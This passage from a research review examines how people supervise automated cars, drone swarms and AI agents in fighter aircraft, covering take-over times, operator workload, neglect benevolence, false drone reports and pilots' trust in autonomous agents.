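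The London Tetris players' times averaged 4.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.2 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for response times with a long tail, about one in six would exceed 7 seconds and one in 17 would exceed 10. Some players would presumably have hurried if they had seen a crash ahead, so these fractions are probably too high for emergencies.

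### Control returns before awareness

In one of the Department for Transport's two scenarios, the request came as the car approached roadworks, and a driver who understood the situation would slow down for a 50 mph limit. In the other, a traffic jam cleared and the driver had to speed up with the traffic. About 17% of participants in London and 10% in Loughborough never reached the target speed. In the half-minute or so after the request, participants looked at the rear-view mirror for an average of a quarter of a second. Five of the 87 never looked in a mirror during their eight drives.

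In London, 88% of Tetris players and 85% of film watchers began to drive without fully putting the activity aside, compared with 17% and 57% in Loughborough. Drivers in London took control by touching the wheel or pedals, whereas those in Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to press a button. Having to say they were ready may have prompted people to put the phone down, but only 24 of the participants were in Loughborough and the study was not designed to test this.

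The evidence that side activities caused poor driving is weaker than it looks. Drivers in London took about 19 seconds to slow down for the roadworks after playing Tetris, but they took just as long after doing nothing. In Loughborough, every group slowed down within about 5 seconds. The simulators may account for much of the difference between the two sites. The study also didn't measure ordinary manual driving for comparison, so it can't show how much automation reduced mirror use.

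*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites better evidence from a road experiment, in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to the amount of attention they normally give the road ahead in manual driving. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 400 metres in that time. Gaze is only an indirect measure of understanding, since people can look at a lorry without noticing that it is about to pull out. But a driver who is not yet looking at the road normally is unlikely to be fully aware of it.

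### Earlier warnings

An automated car can often predict well in advance that its driver will need to take over, for example when it is due to leave the motorway. *When there is no rush to take over* tested a three-stage request for such situations, which gave information, then a warning, then a command. In a simulator experiment with 32 participants, drivers looked at the road and took over faster with the staged request than with a single one, and they were better prepared to do so.

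Staging works only if the car can detect the problem in advance. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The takeover requests came on average 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Hardly any driver could respond in that time, however good the alarm. Researchers choose the lead time in a laboratory, but on the road it depends on what the car's sensors and software can detect. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend better sensors over new kinds of alarm.

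### Monitoring the driver

Cameras and other sensors can estimate how ready a driver is to take over before the car asks for help. For the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*, researchers recorded drivers' gaze, pupil size, heart rate and the skin's electrical response while the drivers played Tetris, then used machine learning to find which signals best indicated readiness. *When Context Dominates* (2026) used a similar range of sensors and varied both the hazard and the driver's mental load.

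Liang and colleagues propose using such predictions to set the lead time:

$$\text{lead time} = \text{predicted take-over time} + \text{buffer}$$

With a 6-second buffer, the car would give 8 seconds' notice to an attentive driver who needs 2 seconds to take over, and 11 seconds' notice to a driver who needs 5 seconds because she is holding a phone. They expect outcomes to get worse again if the lead time is too long, because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. This relationship between lead time and outcomes is still a hypothesis, and they call for experiments to measure it.

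The technologies for predicting take-over time also differ in maturity. Liang and colleagues consider sensors in the steering wheel and pedals well validated, but heart-rate trackers still experimental and prone to noise. They classify gaze tracking inconsistently, as ready for deployment in their text but as emerging in their table.

If the system predicts that a driver needs 11 seconds to take over when an obstacle is 7 seconds away, the car has to slow down by itself, however accurate the prediction. Monitoring is therefore probably most useful before the car asks the driver to take over, for instance to make the car slow down or end automated driving when the driver falls asleep. Predicting take-over time also leaves out much of what matters for readiness, because a driver who steers promptly while a film is still playing would count as ready.

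### Keeping drivers engaged, and practice

In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, mean take-over time was 2.1 seconds with Level 2 systems, which require drivers to watch the road, and 2.8 seconds at Level 3 and above. Drivers might respond better if they never fully disengage, but the higher-level experiments also tended to give them longer lead times and more handheld tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to watching alone. Drivers who are required to watch the road also may not do so comfortably or well. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on Level 2 driving as mixed.

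Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but was driven by a hidden human. The assessors were free to look away, but they generally kept watching the traffic and sometimes wanted to step in before the car asked them to. However, they were experts, the trips were short, and the researchers had asked them to think aloud, which probably helped to keep their minds on the road. A commuter who had used such a car for months might behave very differently.

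Practice has a large effect in the short term. Drivers were one second faster at their second take-over than at their first, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road experiments in which people also got faster over several rides. These gains came within a single experiment, but a driver who has to take over only twice a year would need them to last for months.

### Remote operators

Take-over experiments provide only indirect evidence about people who help a car from a control centre. A driver in the car has felt it brake and may have glanced at the road, while a remote operator opens a video feed without knowing anything about the scene. Like remote operators, the assessors in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' car saw the road ahead on a screen, but they had been riding in the car and following the traffic.

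If drivers need 15 seconds before they watch the road normally, a remote operator probably needs at least as long. That is far too slow for a moving car about to crash, but a stopped taxi would only be delayed. Each delay also holds up other cars waiting for help. In the earlier example of one assistant with 43 cars, adding 15 seconds to every 30-second request would keep the assistant busy 81% of the time instead of 54%, and raise the average wait from 35 seconds to about three minutes. Laboratory tests of remote assistance should therefore start timing when the video appears and include scenes the operator has never seen.

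### How far the results apply to real drivers

Participants in these experiments know that a take-over request is coming. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared lead times of 4, 8 and 12 seconds with 37 participants. About a minute before the request, an experimenter told each person to start the side task, so anyone who noticed the pattern could prepare. Repeated trials also make requests easier to anticipate, and 92 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis tested the same people under several conditions. The published average take-over time is therefore probably shorter than a driver would need for a first, unexpected take-over.

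Simulators may introduce the opposite error, because a crash can't hurt participants and they have less reason to hurry. Only 5 of the 129 experiments used a real car. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road experiment in which drivers responded faster than in a simulator. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, though the drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

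Missing responses are a more serious problem for safety estimates, because a mean take-over time excludes drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot show what lead time is safe. An experiment in which 40 people each took over nine times would probably miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 take-overs.

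The results show that most untrained drivers can begin to steer or brake within about five seconds of an audible request, and that a minority take much longer when nothing forces them to hurry. They also give good reason to think that drivers take longer to regain awareness of their surroundings than to regain control. With a lead time of seven seconds, drivers would often have started to drive without yet knowing what is around them.

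This fits one half of Bainbridge's argument, that people need time to rebuild their picture of a process they have stopped following. These experiments largely don't test the other half, that skills fade when automation takes away daily practice. Participants were used to driving themselves, and a few minutes of automation were too short to erode their skills. A proper test would follow drivers who had let the car do most of their driving for a year and measure how they handled a request to take over that they had no reason to expect.

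## Experiments with one operator and many drones

The fan-out formula applies to operators who control drones one at a time. An operator who can command a whole swarm at once can in principle handle many more. In a US field exercise, one operator directed about 100 robots this way, but the work became much harder when the radio network failed or the operator had to select robots individually. Most other experiments used robots simulated on a computer screen.

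### How a swarm differs from a set of drones

In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of robots whose collective behaviour results from each robot following simple rules about its nearest neighbours. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, simulated 40 wheeled robots that could each sense others within four metres. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. When the operator switched on a second set of rules, robots also moved away from neighbours closer than 1.5 metres and towards those more than 3 metres away. These rules alone let the group cross a field together while staying spread out enough to search it.

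An operator who flies five separate drones gives each one a route and can spot a faulty drone when it leaves that route. A robot in a swarm has no route of its own. If its compass is wrong, its neighbours average the error into their own headings, and the operator may see only that the whole group is veering slightly. Designers can simplify the display by showing the swarm as a heat map. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that this can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults.

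### Ways of commanding a swarm

Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2016), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, survey the methods of control. There are four basic ones:

- Choosing a behaviour: the operator tells the swarm to flock, spread out or stop.
- Setting parameters: the operator adjusts the rules. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), for example, a swarm follows the user's hand as if it were a fluid, and the user can change its viscosity and density to control how flexible and how spread out it is.
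- Changing the environment: the operator places a virtual beacon, and robots respond to it when they are nearby.
- Steering a leader: the operator controls one or a few robots, and the others react to them.

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared beacons with selecting a group of robots and giving them an order. An order affects only the selected robots, whereas a beacon keeps influencing any robots that come near it. Beacons can save the operator from repeating orders, but she has to remember to remove them. The drawback of leaders is that taking control of a single robot can disturb the coordination of the rest, as Kolling (2017) points out in *human swarm interaction overview*.

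Other designs let the operator state a goal. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the robots divide their time between them according to priority. The designers expected this to free the operator from constant supervision, but had not yet tested it with someone doing another task at the same time.

She can also call a prepared play, which is quick but covers only the situations its designers prepared for. Neerincx and colleagues recommend such plays for teams under time pressure. In *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, Calhoun, Bartik, Ruff and colleagues (2021) describe a military control station where the operator calls plays using icons and decides how much of each task to leave to the software. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*,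 researchers have used simple plays, such as grouping and searching, with simulated teams of 50 to 200 robots, but more complicated ones, such as a coordinated rendezvous, only with smaller teams.

### When waiting is better than acting

In the fan-out model, a neglected machine performs worse and worse until someone attends to it, so the operator should respond as soon as possible. But a swarm needs time to settle after each command, and a new command can interrupt the settling. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when leaving the swarm alone for a while improves the result.

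Suppose three robots stand in a row and each can sense only its immediate neighbours. The operator tells them to drive north, but compass errors send one 30 degrees to the left and another 60 degrees to the right. Every two seconds, each robot averages its heading with its neighbours' headings.

| Time since command | Left robot | Middle robot | Right robot | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
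| 0 s | −30° | 0° | 60° | 90° |
| 2 s | −15° | 10° | 30° | 45° |
| 4 s | −2.5° | 8.3° | 20° | 22.5° |
| 6 s | 2.9° | 8.6° | 14.2° | 11.3° |

The robots' disagreement about heading halves every two seconds, and they settle on a heading about 9 degrees to the right of north. An operator who sees them scattering after two seconds might repeat the order. Each robot would misread it again, and the disagreement would return to 90 degrees. If she kept repeating it, the robots would drive apart until they could no longer sense each other. If she waited six seconds instead, the group would move together, slightly off course.

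Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the effect formally and proved that it exists for a class of linear systems. A typical case is a swarm that is moving into one formation when the operator decides that she wants another. The total time until the swarm reaches the new formation is

$$T(t) = t + S(t)$$

where $t$ is how long she waits before giving the command and $S(t)$ is how long the swarm then takes. Waiting helps if $T(t)$ is smaller than $T(0)$ for some positive $t$. For example, the change might take 40 seconds if she orders it immediately. If the drones' current movement happens to bring them closer to their new places, it might take only 25 seconds after a 10-second wait, which saves 5 seconds overall.

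The experimental evidence for neglect benevolence is less direct. Walker and colleagues asked 21 people to guide a swarm of 40 simulated robots to hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and information about the swarm took another 10 seconds to come back. People then gave 36% fewer commands, and the swarm stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as support for neglect benevolence. But people also found fewer targets, 16.7 on average compared with 19.9 without the delay. Since the delay forced them to work with old information, the experiment can't show whether people with up-to-date information would have done better by waiting.

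A display that predicted where each robot would be by the time a new command took visible effect raised the average to 18.9 targets. This was not significantly different from the average without a delay, although a small difference could easily go undetected in an experiment with 21 people.

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* by Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), participants chose how long to wait before ordering a swarm to change shape, and learned to approximate the best moment. Displays that made the robots' progress towards agreement easy to see could improve their performance. Nagavalli and colleagues had proposed in the earlier paper that software should calculate the moment, because people have limited ability to judge it. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating how settled a swarm is from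 the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are following their heading and how closely they are keeping together. Such an estimate could help an operator distinguish a swarm that is still settling from one that is in trouble, even if software doesn't choose the moment for her.

### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Drones crash, run low on power or join a mission late, so the number an operator watches can change from minute to minute. Hunt and colleagues ran two online studies of how such changes affect workload. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and afterwards participants named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

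The first study had 16 participants and used 4 to 20 drones. The number of drones either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. The second study had 18 participants and used 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. The table compares clips that followed a change with clips that had the same number of drones but did not follow a change.

| Change from the previous clip | Rated workload | Accuracy |
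|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 more drones | Same or lower | No clear pattern |
| 2 or 4 fewer drones | Mostly the same or higher | No clear pattern |
| 8 or 12 more drones | Little or no difference | Lower |
| 8 or 12 fewer drones | Little or no difference | Higher |

For example, people tended to find ten drones easier to watch after watching eight than after watching twelve. Hunt and colleagues think that the effort of following a larger swarm lingers after it shrinks, but that a big change makes people start afresh. A simpler explanation is that people who rate their workload every few seconds may repeat their last answer unless the task has clearly changed. Measuring heart rate or brain activity might help to distinguish between these explanations.

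The statistical evidence is also weak. Hunt and colleagues report averages and standard errors but no significance tests. They predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level and say the results support this, but the ratings moved closer to that level as the jumps grew.

They recommend adding drones gradually where possible and using large changes in the number of drones to clear lingering workload. Using a large increase for this seems risky, since large increases made people less accurate. They also point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with unexpected problems. Their results therefore give little indication of how many drones one person can command.

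A larger swarm isn't always more useful. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people online used simulated robots to push an object through a maze. Their completion times suggested that the task had a best number of robots, beyond which adding more slowed it down.

### One commander and 100 robots

The most realistic evidence comes from OFFSET, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme that held six field exercises at military training sites built to resemble towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies one team at the last exercise, in November 2021, and answers its title's question with "Yes!" The team used ground robots and small drones costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each. Printed tags around the site represented clues, civilians, bombs and enemy fighters, and some could disable a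 vehicle that came too close.

The commander worked indoors, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander could launch a prepared mission plan or call a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building. Central software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. The robots were not a swarm in the strict sense, because the central software assigned their tasks.

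Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 scores, or about 3%, reached that level.

Some periods were much busier than average. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while visitors watched. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores showed overload, compared with 5% after the visitors left. Commanders normally waited for the vehicles to launch and clear any traffic jams by themselves. This time the commander stepped in early to get them moving, and overloads followed within the first five minutes. Waiting would probably have saved effort, although the study did not measure whether it would have got the swarm moving faster.

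The number of robots was not the main source of difficulty. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, while the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles operating, and the scores mostly stayed in the normal range.

Adams and colleagues don't calculate how much of the workload came from the environment and how much from the interface, and the two often combined. Later on 17 November, for example, drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky, probably because of the wind. The commander wanted to recall the other drones of that model, but couldn't until the interface was receiving their positions again. At another point the position data were at least half a minute old, which one commander described as "flying blind".

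Both commanders said that choosing vehicles individually added to their workload. They had to do this when real and simulated drones were both available, because the software might otherwise launch a real one near the safety crew. Other demanding jobs included placing a waypoint within two feet of a target and answering colleagues who switched between asking for information and giving new tasks. This fits the theoretical prediction that group commands help less when the operator has to deal with drones one by one.

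A language model might take over some of this work. A commander could say "send two real drones to the east side of the hotel", and the model could choose the vehicles and fill in the menus. It would help less when the network fails, since it would have the same outdated positions as the commander. It could also misinterpret an order, so the commander would need to see its interpretation before any drone moved. A fair test would count the time spent checking and correcting orders as well as the time saved giving them.

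The 3% figure could be too low. The commander couldn't wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers filled in an average value for visual workload, which could hide overloads in a job that is mostly visual. The figure could also be too high, because stress raises heart rate and breathing rate, and the software sometimes recorded heavy physical work when the commander was hardly moving. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions, but they objectively measured only workload, not how many mistakes the commanders made.

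The phrases "one person" and "100 robots" also need qualification. During the visitors' shift, the commander used 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. These totals don't show how many were moving at once. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the central software. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists five human roles, including a swarm operator and a "swarm health engineer". That team's swarm commander planned the mission but did not command the robots directly. An army that planned for one soldier per 100 robots based on these exercises would badly underestimate the staff it needs.

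### Explanations and false reports

Operators who can't watch every drone have to rely on what the drones report. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested how well people follow and check such reports. They showed 90-second recordings of five simulated search missions to 78 online workers, who each saw one mission, and 7 people with drone experience, who saw all five. In the recordings, the drones announced events, such as mist or a person on the ground, and explained how they were responding.

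When two events happened at once, 64% of the workers understood both with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. This suggests that extra detail can make events harder to understand, but only about 16 workers saw each mission, so the difference is two or three people. Median workload was nearly the same, at 86 with brief explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones.

In one mission, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Workers who saw this got 23% of the questions about the situation right, compared with 62.5% for those who saw a drone correctly report mist. Five of the seven experts also believed a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't show this, because it had no group without explanations. Workers who saw the false report often commented that objects in the video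 were hard to recognise, so some may have accepted the report because they had no good way to check it.

The study offers better evidence about divided attention. With one report, more than 80% of workers looked at the video or wanted to. With two reports, one of them false, only about 20% said they had looked at both videos. An operator with dozens of drones would presumably check an even smaller share, so designers need to decide which reports are most important for a person to check.

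Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend prioritising uncertain decisions and those that could jeopardise the mission, and showing no more than four critical pieces of information. They also suggest helping users check a decision, for instance by showing the picture it was based on. Their prototype displayed the detailed explanation, with its picture, only when the drone's confidence was low. This saves attention, but when a drone is confident and wrong, the operator would not see the picture that could reveal the mistake. Showing the picture every time would be safer for decisions such as abandoning a search to follow someone.

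### Real equipment and real opponents

Simulations leave out problems that can make up most of an operator's work. Users of *Fluidic Body* complained about lag when steering physical robots, but not when using the same controller in virtual reality. The radio link could send commands only ten times a second, and the two-wheeled robots had to turn before they could move. At OFFSET, the real vehicles got stuck, lost contact and sometimes crashed, while the simulated ones carried out their tasks automatically and never blocked each other. Simulations therefore probably overstate how many real drones a person can manage.

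The participants also differ from the people who would do the job. Most were members of the public with a few minutes of training, while the OFFSET commanders had worked on their system for four years. Neither group's results show how a soldier would perform after a few weeks or months of training.

None of these experiments tested deliberate jamming or deception in any depth. The network failures at OFFSET had some of the same effects as jamming, but nobody timed them to do the most damage. The false reports in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's videos were meant to represent unintentional errors. An enemy could place decoys to trigger several false reports at once, when operators are least likely to check each one.

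An opponent could also exploit neglect benevolence. An operator who has learned to let a scattered swarm settle might also wait while the opponent jams it or feeds it false positions. Training operators to wait is safe only if they can also tell when the swarm is not recovering. No operator in these studies had to make that judgement against an active opponent.

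## Simulator and flight trials with fighter pilots

A fighter pilot can share work with an autonomous agent in two ways. The agent can fly the pilot's aircraft while the pilot supervises it and does other jobs, much like the driver of an automated car. Or the pilot can keep flying and give tasks to uncrewed wingmen, which is closer to commanding a small group of drones. Test teams have flown both arrangements and published some measurements of pilots' trust in an agent that flies their aircraft, but very little on how many wingmen a pilot can direct.

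### An AI agent at the controls

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the best-known trials, under its Air Combat Evolution programme. The programme started with dogfights, or close-range duels between aircraft. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), pilots have to master dogfighting before moving on to more complicated missions.

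In a 2020 competition, agents from eight companies flew simulated F-16s. Heron Systems' agent won and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). Because the pilot was the agent's opponent, the match tested the agent's flying but not whether a pilot could work with it.

The programme then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that software can fly. Four organisations first tested their agents against simulated adversaries (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A in a dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A for safety and could disengage the agent (Defense One, 2024). They never had to do so during the dogfights, according to the Air Force's own account (Kohler, 2024).

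That statement covers only the dogfights, not all 21 test flights. Even 21 flights would be a small sample. An agent that needed to be disengaged on one flight in eight, on average, would still have about a 6% chance of completing 21 flights without being disengaged. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system.

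The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could disengage the agent several seconds earlier if its approach looked wrong, but could hardly correct a sudden bad turn at that range. Safety therefore also depended on the limits that engineers had built into the agent.

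DARPA did not reveal who won. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the commandant of the test pilot school said the agents "performed well in general". The fights were simpler than real combat. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A lacked real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative adversaries or contested environments, where an enemy might jam its signals. A pilot who learned to trust the agent in these conditions would not know how far to trust it when it had to find the enemy on its own.

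In a later experiment on the same aircraft, software supervised the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a system that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within its safety limits. The system completed all 14 test points in a week of flights, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Like automatic ground collision avoidance, which air forces already use as a last resort, it can act in the final second when a person cannot. However, engineers must be able to define the limits in advance, which is much easier for avoiding the ground than for avoiding an attack on the wrong aircraft.

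### Centaur in the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur in 2025. It specialises in combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and fire missiles from long range. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights between 28 May and 3 June. By the third, Centaur was manoeuvring a Gripen E against a crewed Gripen D and signalling to its pilot when to fire simulated missiles. In some runs, testers switched off the data from external command and control to see how well the agent performed without it.

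Accounts differ on who was flying the Gripen E. Saab's press release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), says the aircraft "gave control to Centaur", the AI agent. Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) also says the agent had full control, with a safety pilot on standby. But Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* says the first two flights used a simulator, and that in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands.

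A pilot who carries out each command by hand can reject one by not following it, while a pilot who has handed over control has to notice the mistake and take the aircraft back. Studying the team would therefore require a different experiment for each arrangement. TWZ's account doesn't include the number of disengagements or any measure of trust, so it doesn't show how the pilot used whichever option he had. Saab says the agent will free up "brain power" for the pilot to do other things. Testing that would require giving pilots other tasks and measuring whether they did them better with the agent.

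### Measuring trust in flight

Several experiments connected with Air Combat Evolution gave pilots a second task. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots act as mission managers in live flight while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tried to infer trust from whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot checked on it, and the pilot's mental workload, then compared these measures with conventional trust ratings.

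Unlike a questionnaire after landing, these measures can show when trust changed. But each is ambiguous by itself. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may trust it, or may be too busy to look. Measuring workload at the same time helps to tell these apart, since few checks suggest trust when workload is low and overload when it is high.

None of the three measures shows whether the trust was justified. Highland and colleagues left classifying trust as appropriate, too high or too low to future work, which would need a record of how reliable the agent was at each moment. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, about a company that modelled pilots' trust for the programme, also describes comparing trust with the agent's abilities as the next step.

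Pilots' ratings of an agent also varied with the difficulty of the opponent in *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2024). Six test pilot students rated the agent's behaviour in dogfights against adversaries of low, medium and high difficulty. A human pilot flew the aircraft as the agent directed, so the students could judge its choices without the risk of having a machine at the controls. With six raters, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a reason to include harder fights when certifying a pilot's trust in an agent.

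Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tried to improve how pilots divide their attention. Participants did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while an agent appeared to fly, though its control was simulated. They performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when a system helped them calibrate their attention. Better performance on the combat-related tasks does not by itself mean that pilots supervised the agent better, or that the system would help them catch the agent's mistakes.

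### How MOHICAN built its team measures

The French MOHICAN project tested a virtual assistant that takes on jobs inside the cockpit without replacing the pilot. The French defence procurement agency supported it through a research programme that Thales and Dassault Aviation managed. *The machine as a partner* uses the project to explain a design method called PRODEC. Designers start with experts' accounts of how they do a job, turn these into a list of functions for people and machines, and revise the list after watching them work together.

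The researchers first interviewed fighter pilots and broke their missions down into processes. Three processes, including piloting, ran throughout a flight, while eight others, such as avoiding a threat from the ground, arose only at certain times. From these processes the researchers derived 21 functions and divided them between pilot and assistant. Three pilots then flew five rounds of simulations lasting about an hour each, with harder missions each time. A hidden person stood in for some parts of the system that had not been built yet. After each round, the researchers compared what the pilots had planned to do with what they did, and changed the assistant accordingly.

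In one round, the researchers found that pilots needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading, so they added these to the next version. In easy conditions, pilots trusted it and worked with it well. When the mission became harder and took up most of their attention, their trust fell sharply.

To put numbers on such observations, the researchers worked upwards from raw measurements. In their notation,

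$$C_j = g_j(\{m_i\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_k = f_k(\{C_j\})$$

where $m_i$ are low-level measurements such as heart rate or reaction time, $C_j$ are intermediate criteria such as workload, and $T_k$ are the final scores for performance, trust and collaboration. The table shows how they measured some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Experts' assessment of whether the pilot completed the mission, managed fuel and time, and took acceptable risks; eye tracking to see whether the pilot processed the assistant's messages |
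| Efficiency | Time that pilot and assistant spent on each interaction |
| Reliability | Bugs and faults in the assistant |
| Awareness and workload | An index calculated from the pilot's activity and the situation |
| Transparency and usability | Interviews and questionnaires |

The workload index largely agreed with the pilots' heart rates, which is some evidence that it measured something real. The functions $f_k$ and $g_j$ are weaker because they rest on expert judgement. A team that counts compliance as trust would score a pilot who acts on eight of an assistant's 12 warnings at 67%, even if the four he ignored were false and he relied on the assistant exactly as much as he should have.

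The drop in trust is also hard to interpret. The pilots may have been wrong to stop trusting the assistant when they needed it most, or they may have noticed that it coped badly with hard missions. The researchers also changed the assistant and the difficulty between rounds while the pilots gained practice, so comparisons between rounds can't isolate the effect of any one change. Making changes between rounds is a reasonable way to design an assistant, but three pilots are too few to validate a general measure of trust. *The machine as a partner* describes calibrating the measures as unfinished work.

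### Four wingmen in a simulator

A pilot can't eliminate every problem with uncrewed wingmen by using a safety switch, because the wingmen are separate aircraft. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each participant flew against enemy air defences for up to 15 minutes at a time and commanded four wingmen from a tablet in the cockpit.

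Each mission had five radar signals, and participants had to attack the real radars and ignore the decoys. The wingmen combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each signal. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack, but in some missions the scores were wrong. Participants could check the scores by opening each wingman's sensor data.

On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions with mostly correct scores and 2.4 in the two with mostly wrong ones. Participants also identified the signals less accurately when the scores were mostly wrong. A report after each decision told them whether they had been right, which helped them notice that something was wrong, but noticing did not fully prevent the loss of accuracy. Combat pilots would often get such a report too late or not at all.

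Displaying a machine's confidence, a common recommendation for transparency, helps only if the machine is usually less confident when it is wrong. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, cite research in which people calibrated their trust better when a system continually displayed its confidence instead of only its overall reliability. In Scielzo and Lin's bad missions, however, the confidence display misled people.

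Scielzo and Lin conclude that early impressions anchored trust, because trust was higher in a mission that began with three correct scores and ended with two wrong ones than in a mission that began with wrong scores and ended with correct ones. However, the mission that began with correct scores also had more correct scores in total, which could explain the difference without anchoring.

Their evidence on workload is more limited. In two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to fly around them. In one of these missions, people who reported a higher workload identified signals less accurately (correlation −0.45). The researchers found no such relationship elsewhere and suspect that avoiding the boats was not demanding enough.

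Every participant had four wingmen, so the experiment can't show whether four is too many or whether a pilot could manage eight. It suggests that the number of aircraft may be the wrong way to judge how much a pilot can manage. Participants received only five signals in 15 minutes, each requiring a decision, and the wingmen worked almost like a single sensor. Four wingmen on four unrelated tasks would probably need far more attention. The training company CAE employed both researchers and paid for the study. An independent replication that varied the number of wingmen and the intensity of the fighting would be valuable.

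Pilots will also care about how a wingman flies when it is close to them, which a score for finding radars would not measure. In *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024) propose measures of how comfortable and natural its movements feel to a human pilot, but they had not yet tested these measures on pilots.

### Wingmen in the air by the end of 2026

Early flights used older drones as stand-ins for the US collaborative combat aircraft. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, a jet drone from General Atomics, over Nevada. The company paid for the demonstration, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. In February, The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reported a second test in which the pilot had the drone change its route, fly patrols and carry out simulated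 attacks. By June an F-35 had also flown paired with an MQ-20.

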